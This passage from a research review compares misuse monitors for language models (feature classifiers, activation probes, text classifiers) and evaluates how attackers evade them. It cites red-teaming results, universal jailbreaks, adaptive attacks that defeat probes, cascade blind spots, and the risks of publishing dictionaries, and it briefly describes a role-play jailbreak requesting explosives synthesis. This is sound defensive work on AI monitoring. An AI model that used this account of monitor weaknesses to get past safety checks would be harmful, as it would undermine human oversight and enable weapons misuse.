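where x_ij is the value of feature i at token j. This has almost the same form as MultiMax, with features in place of learned heads. Max-pooled features should therefore be good at finding a short attack in a long prompt and prone to false alarms on long harmless ones.

Each feature is zero on most tokens, which gives some protection against misfires, but this may not be enough on very long inputs. At the earlier example's rate of one misfire in 10,000 tokens, a feature would misfire about 90 times in a 900,000-token prompt. To keep the chance of any misfire in that prompt to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 90 million tokens.

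Max-pooling can mislead even when every feature fires correctly. A large code repository might handle passwords in one file and scan a network in another. The classifier would add the two together as if someone had asked for a tool that does both. Pooling within short windows and keeping the highest-scoring window would avoid this:

s = b + max_t Σ_i w_i max_j x_ij, with j limited to the window ending at t

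This would be easy to test on existing dictionaries, but nobody seems to have published a test on misuse requests. Tillman and Mossing had good results with ordinary max-pooling, but their passages were a few hundred tokens long, thousands of times shorter than Gemini's long prompts.

The closest work on sparse-autoencoder features in computer security may be *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025). Unlike finding bugs, which requires judging what code does, detecting misuse requires judging what someone wants the code for, and the code alone may not reveal that.

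### Asking a language model directly

The simplest text classifier is a capable language model with a question attached. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained harassment or violence and used as the score

s = (model's raw score for "Yes") − (model's raw score for "No")

Prompting a language model to classify text takes no labelled data and was a strong baseline. Probes and feature classifiers outperformed it only when they had enough training examples. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and it tended to make the results worse on harassment and violence.

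The comparison probably understates what direct questioning can do. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4o.

A company with plenty of labelled data could instead train a small model for the task. Tillman and Mossing did not include this in their experiments, but they report anecdotally, without figures, that a much smaller moderation model trained on a different, larger dataset matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. If this holds generally, such a company could match the accuracy of feature classifiers without training a dictionary.

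Prompt wording can greatly affect how well a weaker model detects attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tried four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether text contained an attack. On malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tool outputs, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93%, which told the model to act as a security analyst, also wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The best usable prompt caught 46.0% of attacks at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while a linear probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. Wording seemed to matter less for the Gemini monitors. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, and each only traded misses for false alarms.

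Fomin's judge returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so each prompt gave a fixed balance of misses and false alarms. Tillman and Mossing's method produces a score, so an operator can adjust that balance by setting a threshold, as with any probe.

### Detection by type of attack

Fomin also compared the linear probe with two monitors that Meta released for public use. LlamaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. PromptGuard 2 is a much smaller text classifier, with 86 million parameters, for jailbreaks and planted instructions. These are the shares of attacks that each monitor caught, with the probe's threshold set to 0.9:

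| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool responses | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
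| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The blanks are there because PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard cannot represent tool responses in their input format.

Plain harmful requests are the category closest to cyber misuse, and LlamaGuard detected them much better than the probe did. When Fomin set both to a false positive rate of 3.0%, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and the probe caught 63.9%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, because Meta trained LlamaGuard for this category, while Fomin always tested the probe on a dataset it had not been trained on. When the probe's training data contained no plain harmful requests at all, the share it caught at its default threshold fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

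The probe did better on instructions hidden in other material, where LlamaGuard and the prompted judge were weak, but its lead depends on the threshold. At PromptGuard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of the instructions hidden in emails, code or tables, while PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%. PromptGuard 2 was also well ahead on jailbreaks and password extraction. A monitor for a busy service needs a false positive rate at least that low, so the probe's results at 3% or 4% make it look better than it would be in practice.

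Fine-tuning a small text classifier doesn't guarantee a good monitor. Fomin tested two public detectors built on DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. ProtectAI's detector caught none of the plain harmful requests. Deepset's caught 99.8% of them but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Both companies had trained their detectors to find planted instructions rather than plain harmful requests. None of Fomin's categories covers cyber misuse specifically.

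### Rakuten's personal-data detector

The best-documented use of a feature classifier in a commercial product is the personal-data detector that Goodfire built for the Japanese company Rakuten. Rakuten uses it to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents before further processing. Goodfire describes it as the first known case of a business using sparse autoencoders to guard a language model.

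For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the detector on real customer messages, so it used text written by a language model. When it tested several methods on real messages, the feature classifier found more of the personal data than classifiers on raw activations, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. This is one of the few published cases in which features clearly worked better than raw activations after a shift from synthetic to real text.

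Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and the detector labels individual tokens instead of whole prompts. In tests on familiar data, features did better on Japanese and mixed Japanese-English text, but not on English alone.

Goodfire fine-tuned a DeBERTa text classifier, considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task. It matched the feature classifier when a method had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking at least half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues for features because a company can add new detectors without disturbing the existing ones, but the same is true of linear probes.

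The feature classifier's main advantage over large language models was cost. It was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. These savings are smaller than those from the Gemini probes, which don't need a separate language model. When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data itself, its F1 was 51%, against 96% for the classifier that read its features.

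Text length was also a problem here, because activations tend to grow with it, which can cause errors in a classifier trained on short texts. Goodfire therefore split test messages into 128-token sections, overlapping by 32 tokens, and ran the model on each section separately. This suits personal data, since a phone number is recognisable from a few words around it. But judging a request for help with an attack may depend on something the user wrote thousands of tokens earlier, such as whose network it is, which the model would not see when processing a short section.

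## What does being able to read the features add?

A developer could use readable features to find faults in the training data, to explain to a reviewer why the monitor flagged a particular request, or to audit the whole classifier before deploying it. The evidence is strongest for finding faults in the training data, although simpler methods have found some of the same faults.

### Faults in the training data

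A feature classifier's weights show which features it relies on, and the training requests that activate a feature show what that feature responds to. When Bricken and colleagues inspected their bioweapons classifiers this way, they often found a feature with a large negative weight, which lowered a request's harm score. It responded to academic formatting instructions, such as asking for 2,000 words with headers in italics. Formatting is unrelated to whether someone wants a weapon, but in the synthetic data these instructions appeared mostly in harmless requests.

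The feature was active in 10% to 15% of requests in three synthetic sets. The team set it to zero and retrained the classifier. Scores fell on all but two of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. The feature had evidently been raising scores on synthetic data without making the classifier better at judging human-written requests. A developer with only synthetic test data might well have restored the feature after seeing those scores fall.

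Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in the data for their harmful-intent classifiers. One of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection, Alpaca, contained questions, but the harmful requests were all instructions. A monitor trained on this data could have learned to treat any question as safe. The team also removed formatting differences such as closing brackets before training. They were unsure whether they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone.

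Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether ordinary probes could also reveal such faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a feature that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, as ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. The team then took a linear probe trained on the same dataset and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text. The probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same fault.

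Their other example was a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and the labels often looked wrong. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. A linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, but the single feature classified them more accurately.

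A dictionary still has an advantage over a linear probe when a dataset has several faults. The probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its highest-scoring examples may show only the strongest pattern. Features can separate a formatting habit from a missing type of question, and a developer can check each one.

Using features can also cost less than having a language model read the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two methods describe differences between sets of texts. The language model cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences. In another test, the team hid ten texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Features recovered the hidden patterns, while the language model found them only some of the time, depending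 on the order of the texts. The study did not test linear probes on these tasks.

A developer can find only the faults for which the dictionary has features. Jiang and colleagues used a public dictionary from Goodfire, which had removed many of the harmful features before release. The missing features should hardly affect a search for formatting habits, but they would matter more to someone checking whether a training set covers enough kinds of weapons request.

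### Features that depend on one dataset

A sensible label does not guarantee that a feature will be useful on new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* introduces a retention score to identify features whose weight depends on a single training dataset. For feature j, the score is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

where w_j is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on every dataset, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum picks the dataset whose removal reduces the weight most. A score near 1 means the weight holds up whichever dataset is missing. A negative score means that leaving out one dataset reverses the feature's effect.

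Suppose a classifier trains on three datasets, and only dataset B has attacks hidden in emails.

| | Email header feature | Explosives feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight without A | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Weight without B | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight without C | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Retention score | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1 | 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 |

The email feature gets most of its weight from dataset B. The classifier has probably learned to treat emails as a sign of misuse, which would cause many false alarms in an office.

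A relevant feature can also get a low score. If only one dataset contains bioweapons requests, a feature for aerosolising pathogens will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out, so someone still has to check what the feature responds to. The score works best when several independent sources cover each kind of misuse.

Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. A simpler check, whether a feature fires much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, would have missed 6 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. One of those 6 kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out.

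The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. The Llama figure falls to 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7. The shares also depend on how many features Fomin counts. At a cut-off of 0.5, shortcuts made up 25% of the top 20 features and 43% of the top 200.

Removing the shortcuts made almost no difference. On Llama, the average AUROC across datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts went from 0.867 to 0.866. On Gemma, setting the 22 shortcuts to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry much the same information and compensate for the missing ones. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the features 96.6% of the time, so plenty of such information remained. Correcting the data avoids this problem, because no formatting feature can help the classifier separate harmful requests from harmless ones if both have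 the same formatting.

### Explaining a single flag

When a classifier uses a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to the score is its value times its weight. Fomin gives the example of a jailbreak that asks the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and explain how to synthesise "energetic materials". The classifier gave it a 0.896 probability of being malicious. These are the six largest contributions (rounding accounts for small differences):

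| Feature label | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 1.62 | 9.84 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 0.77 | 17.55 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 6.09 | 1.77 | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 1.00 | 4.04 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 0.98 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| Robot or persona role-play | 1.05 | 2.88 | 3.01 |

This explanation fits the prompt, which does use role-play to ask about explosives, but it omits everything that lowered the score. Fomin lists only ten features, all with positive contributions, which add up to about 59.7. A probability of 0.896 corresponds to a total score of only about 2.2, so the bias and the unlisted features must have contributed about −57.5. A reviewer would see overwhelming evidence of an attack, even though a 4% drop in the listed contributions would have reversed the decision.

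Some of the labels don't fit the prompt either. The prompt is in plain English, but the third-largest contribution comes from a feature for non-English or encoded text. The list also includes features for garbled characters, multilingual text and inappropriate content involving minors. These four features make up about 30% of the listed total, while the feature for chemicals and explosives makes up about 5%.

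Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention score:

adjusted contribution = z_j w_j r_j

where z_j is the feature's value. In the invented example, suppose a request gives the email feature a value of 3.0 and the explosives feature a value of 2.0. Their ordinary contributions are 6.0 and 3.0, so the email header looks like the main reason for the flag. After the adjustment they are 0.6 and 2.4, and explosives come first.

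In a test on 1,000 prompts, including retention in the ranking changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of them. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. A ranking that includes retention is almost bound to produce this difference, so the difference does not show that the new explanations are better. They may mislead a reviewer, because the classifier still uses the unadjusted weights. For example, if an email header caused a false alarm, the reviewer needs to know, but the new ranking might leave it out. Showing the retention score next to the ordinary contribution would be safer.

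*Looking Inside*, a post from Fomin's company, Zenity Labs, gives a practical reason for wanting such explanations. Customers may not want an outside security firm to read their conversations with AI agents, and a list of features can show why a conversation was flagged without revealing its text. The company acknowledges that many features fire at once and that some are hard to interpret or off-topic.

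In Zenity's design, a linear probe on raw activations flags inputs, and a separate feature classifier provides the explanation. The two often disagreed on the instructions planted in emails, code and tables, so the explanation may have little to do with why the probe flagged an input.

Nobody seems to have tested whether feature explanations help reviewers make better decisions about misuse, and Fomin leaves human evaluation to future work. The closest study may be a pilot in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). Five PhD students in interpretability or related fields spent 30 minutes using a feature-based tool to examine a classifier of news articles. They liked the tool overall, but commonly asked to see the whole article instead of a snippet, and most wanted a list of every feature active on a text. Some doubted the quality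 of the features, partly because they could not always reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own test sentences.

Reviewers of biology or cyber flags may often need to read the request itself, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could both activate features for pathogens and aerosols. The features might still save time by pointing to the relevant passage. A classifier that uses max-pooling can record where each feature peaked. An attention probe can also show which tokens raised its score, but it doesn't label what it detected in them.

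### How reliable are the labels?

An explanation is only as good as its feature labels. A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. A common way to check a label is to ask a language model to predict, from the label alone, which other texts will activate the feature.

Labels written this way are often good. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a feature's label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With labels from the paper's own labelling method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

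Some feature labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Shortening a label can also remove important information. In Fomin's example, the feature with the largest weight is labelled "harmful AI responses", but Zenity Labs describes the same feature as detecting replies that are factually incorrect, inconsistent or potentially harmful. A reviewer who saw only the short label would not know that an ordinary factual mistake might activate the feature.

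Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label will probably mention only "Tom", and it will still get a perfect score on the usual check. In an informal test, the team turned some of its labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activity. About half the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

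*DECODE* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time can miss gaps caused by feature absorption. An auditor might approve a feature labelled "dangerous pathogens" without learning that it doesn't fire on anthrax requests because another feature fires instead. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which one accurate label fits many different features. Two features could both be labelled "dangerous pathogens" but fire on different requests.

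### Auditing the whole classifier

The easiest classifier to audit is the two-level decision tree that Bricken and colleagues drew for bioweapons requests. It has three yes-or-no tests and four outcomes, so an auditor can follow every path and notice gaps. For example, it has no test for toxins, so a request about one might go unflagged. A five-level tree, the size that did best on the team's validation data, can have up to 31 tests and 32 outcomes. That makes it harder to check, and it is still less accurate than logistic regression. The team suggests using a tree when ease of understanding matters more than performance, which is probably not the case for a bioweapons monitor used on its own.

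Dugan and colleagues tried to make a larger classifier auditable by removing the features they could not explain. They used features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B to detect AI-written text. They scored each feature's label by how well a language model could use it to predict how strongly the feature activated in 50 texts. They then discarded features whose labels scored 0.7 or less and fitted a logistic regression to the rest.

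The effect of using only well-labelled features depended on the dictionary. On an unfamiliar test set, a classifier using a dictionary further trained on text from the task had 89.1% recall at a 5% false positive rate with all features and 89.2% with only the well-labelled ones. With the general dictionary, recall fell from 81.8% to 61.3%. A developer who wants every feature to have a reliable label may therefore need to train the dictionary further on text from the task first.

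The team also checked whether the labels explained the classifier's decisions. For each feature, a language model rewrote documents to remove only what the label described, and the team compared the change in score with the feature's measured importance. The rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and from 0.36 to 0.62 on more varied text. Restricting the classifier to well-labelled features improved the match in every comparison. The same kind of test would suit a misuse monitor. If a feature is labelled "aerosols", removing references to aerosols from a request should lower its score by roughly the amount the feature contributed.

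The audit also helped explain why the detectors were nearly perfect on peer reviews. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 AI-written reviews and only 11 human ones. Dugan and colleagues argue that a consistent quirk like this may be legitimate evidence of AI writing, and that the company running the detector should decide whether to use it. The decision to exclude such a feature is simpler for a bioweapons monitor, because a request's formatting doesn't indicate whether it is dangerous.

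### Cleaning the data and deploying a linear probe

A developer can use a dictionary to improve the training data and then deploy a different kind of monitor. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that features are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. They point out that most of the disappointing results come from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. A request for help with a weapon is a known concept, but a formatting habit that happens to predict the label is usually not known in advance.

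Smith and colleagues in effect followed this approach when they used features to clean their data and then got their best results from a linear probe. They note that the dictionary can come from a different model than the one being monitored, since the faults are in the text. A developer could examine the requests with a small public model and its dictionary, correct them, and train a probe on the larger model's activations. The developer would not need to train a new dictionary each time the larger model changed.

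The size of the benefit is uncertain. Smith and colleagues presume that their probe would have generalised less well with the uncleaned data, but they give no score for that case. The developer has to correct the requests rather than the activations, because removing unwanted information from activations can make a probe less accurate. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset, the linear probe's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that indicate an attack.

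Deploying a linear probe does not rule out explanations based on features. If the dictionary and the probe use the same layer, the probe's score, apart from its own bias, splits into

w · a = Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · b_dec + w · r

where w is the probe's weight vector, dᵢ is the decoder column for feature i, and r is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each term in the sum is a feature's contribution to the score that raised the alarm, so no second classifier is needed. The last term shows how much of the score the features cannot explain. This does require a dictionary for the monitored model, but the encoder would have to run only on flagged requests, which would take little compute even on a busy service.

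## How well do the monitors withstand deliberate evasion?

All three kinds of monitor can miss far more attacks when people try to evade them. Anthropic's combination of probes and text classifiers is the best-tested defence and performed well against paid red-teamers. Outside experts broke an earlier version that used only text classifiers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a feature classifier.

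### Attackers and distribution shift

Under ordinary distribution shift, requests change for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as users writing in another language or a new research topic becoming popular. A monitor's average error rate on such requests is a reasonable guide to how it will do on more of them. An attacker, however, looks for requests that the monitor gets wrong, so the average matters less than how long it takes to find one.

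Suppose a monitor misses 2% of harmful requests, and someone keeps rewording a single request. If each version had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the attacker would have a 64% chance of success within 50 attempts and a 98% chance within 200. An attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer attempts.

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber monitors on attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks and on attacks that an automated red-teaming system had disguised. The probes were not trained on either set. The study shows that results on one kind of test can be a poor predictor of results on the other.

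| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The probe was the most robust of the three monitors on known jailbreaks but the weakest on the red-teaming prompts, so a developer who tested only on known jailbreaks would have overestimated its robustness.

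### What an attacker may have

How hard a monitor is to evade depends on what the attacker can see and use. There are roughly four levels of access:

- **The chat interface only.** The attacker sees the model's replies but not whether a monitor flagged anything. This is the position of a customer whose provider reviews flags later.
- **Feedback on flags.** A service that blocks or reroutes flagged requests at once shows the attacker which attempts failed.
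- **The model's weights.** The attacker can study the activations that a monitor reads. Someone with a model's weights can also run it with no monitor at all, so this matters most when a small open model screens messages for a stronger closed one.
- **The monitor itself.** An insider or a thief could test attempts privately, without triggering an alarm. Publishing a dictionary gives away part of a feature classifier.

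*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes non-adaptive attackers, who may learn from the model's refusals but don't use a monitor's output, from adaptive attackers, who use the output of the deployed monitor or a similar one. The paper proposes a monitor with a secret key, so that knowing how the method works is not enough to reproduce the deployed version.

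### Probes and features

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible. The probes had trouble even with attacks that involved little adaptation, since the red-teaming system tried to disguise each attack only once. An earlier version of the system, which used feedback over several rounds, was not significantly better.

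Some of their other probes missed fewer of these prompts but flagged more harmless ones. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.9%, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more usable variant of the rolling-window probe, which pooled its scores differently, missed 23.0%, close to Flash's result, but flagged nearly twice as many harmless security questions as the original probe.

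An attacker who optimises against an activation monitor can evade it completely. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted ones. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), however, a probe on a Llama model still caught 65% of the attacks written to lower its score.

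The main evidence on features comes from *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Li, Srinivas and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt could substantially alter which features fired, and they judged features too fragile for reliable monitoring without further processing. They did not train a misuse classifier on the features, so it is uncertain how such changes would affect a classifier that combines hundreds of them.

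Anthropic is more optimistic about activations, arguing in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its final output. Differences in access help reconcile the two positions. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker worked on an open model and could check every attempt against the probe, while Anthropic's red-teamers had only an interface to a closed model.

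### Text classifiers

Text classifiers also do worse against adaptive attackers, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies the text of prompts and replies. It cut one automated attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It seems to have done little against another, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts and succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% with no safeguard.

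*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) has a more encouraging result for monitors that read records of what AI agents did. A language model used feedback from a monitor to rewrite parts of records the monitor had caught, with up to five attempts per record. Between 0 and 5 of 40 records escaped detection, depending on the monitor and the type of misuse. This was a mild test because the attacker could only edit stored records, not have the agent try a different approach.

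### Anthropic's combined system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most thorough public test of a deployed design, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave red-teamers eight target questions and access to the defended model. It offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the questions.

Language models graded the answers against a list of key details. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic compared four systems by how many of these turned up per thousand queries:

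| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production requests refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
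| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first change addressed the problem that a request and its reply can each look harmless when judged separately. The later changes mainly saved compute. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the probe's score counts slightly more than the classifier's in the combined score.

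Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first published system, which also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran without affecting users. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, that rate would produce 5,000 refusals, at least 98% of them mistaken.

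Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no strategy that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the others, because the low count could be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, which makes them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

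The bounty programme may also underestimate what the best attackers can do. No participant found a strategy that got all eight questions answered on the third system either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper does not report a similar break of the final version.

Government testers have repeatedly found ways past commercial safeguards. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that one such finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended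 systems. The institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### What a second monitor adds

If any monitor can be evaded, an obvious response is to use several. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and either can block a request. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second monitor adds nothing. Between these extremes, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula

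share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the monitors' failures. With both miss rates at 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves 5.5% of attacks undetected, more than five times as many as independence would.

If an attacker keeps trying and each attempt is independent, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100. The operator then gets about 99 flags to act on before an attempt succeeds, instead of 9. But the attacker may also learn which requests get past both monitors, and that would shrink the advantage.

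Blocking whenever either monitor objects also adds false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts.

When a cascade saves compute by running its second stage only on exchanges the first stage flags, an attack that fools the first stage never reaches the second. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for the first-stage probe, which sends on about 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses.

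Multiplying miss rates from separate tests can underestimate how often attacks succeed, because a real attacker works against the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards, excluding the guard model, one at a time, all six failed on the same 47% of harmful tasks. When they attacked the six together, 57% of the tasks succeeded. Much of the correlation between failures arose because some tasks were easier to get past every safeguard. These tests used a small, weakly protected model, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems.

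### Would features and raw activations fail together?

Feature classifiers and linear probes are likely to have overlapping failures. The encoder computes features from the model's activation at a given layer, so the features cannot contain any information about a request that the activation lacks. If a disguise keeps the model from representing a request as dangerous at that layer, both monitors will miss it. They also usually learn from the same labelled requests, so they can pick up the same spurious correlations.

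The overlap is only partial, because features can change while most of the activation stays the same. When Li and colleagues ran linear probes on the prompts they had altered to disturb features, the probes' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. A probe could therefore back up a feature classifier against an attacker who targets only the features, though an attacker who knows about both would presumably target both. *When Benchmarks Lie* also reports attacks that features caught but a linear probe on the same layer mostly missed.

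Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, provide indirect evidence about evasion. They replaced the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so that the rest of the model had to work from the features. They then tested attacks developed on ordinary models against other models, both ordinary and altered. For one type of attack, the median success rate was 15.3% on ordinary models and 8.2% on altered ones. For another, it was 8.8% and 7.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some attacks may therefore affect features and raw activations differently, but this experiment changed the model and did not test a monitor.

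Across 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from combining feature classifiers with ordinary methods. This is a more direct sign that the two kinds of classifier overlap in their failures, because some combination should have helped if they often failed on different examples. None of those tests involved an adaptive attacker.

A probe is probably better combined with a text classifier than with a feature classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The test used a fixed collection of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, which would favour the probe if the red-teamers had been working against text classifiers, as seems likely. Text classifiers from two different companies may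 not fail independently either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that when language models from different companies both make a mistake, they usually give the same answer.

Nobody seems to have published how closely a feature classifier's misses correlate with a linear probe's on misuse requests. A developer with both monitors could measure this by running them on the same attacks and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. The test should include attacks aimed at both monitors at once, since attacks aimed at only one would make the other look like a better backup than it is.

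## Does publishing the features help attackers?

Publishing a dictionary probably gives attackers little help in most settings, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The best indirect evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found a serious weakness in their own classifiers by reading features. The risk is likely greatest when a company uses a public model to monitor a closed one. Attackers can then study the public model on their own computers, and they have to evade it because they can't run the closed model themselves.

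### What a developer can publish

A feature classifier has several parts, and its developer can publish some and withhold others.

| Part | What an attacker could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Method | How such monitors work in general |
| Dictionary | Which features fire on a text, if the attacker can also run the model |
| Feature labels | Roughly what each feature responds to |
| Classifier weights and threshold | Which features raise or lower the score, and how high a score triggers a flag |
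| Training data | Which patterns the classifier may have learned, including spurious ones |

Some of these parts are much more useful together. The weights are of little use without the dictionary, because they refer to its features by number. The dictionary alone does not show which features a particular monitor uses. But someone with the dictionary and the training data could fit a classifier much like the deployed one, so an operator who publishes both gains little by keeping the weights secret.

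### Public dictionaries

Google has published some of the largest collections. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. They did so because the high cost of training a full set limited research outside industry.

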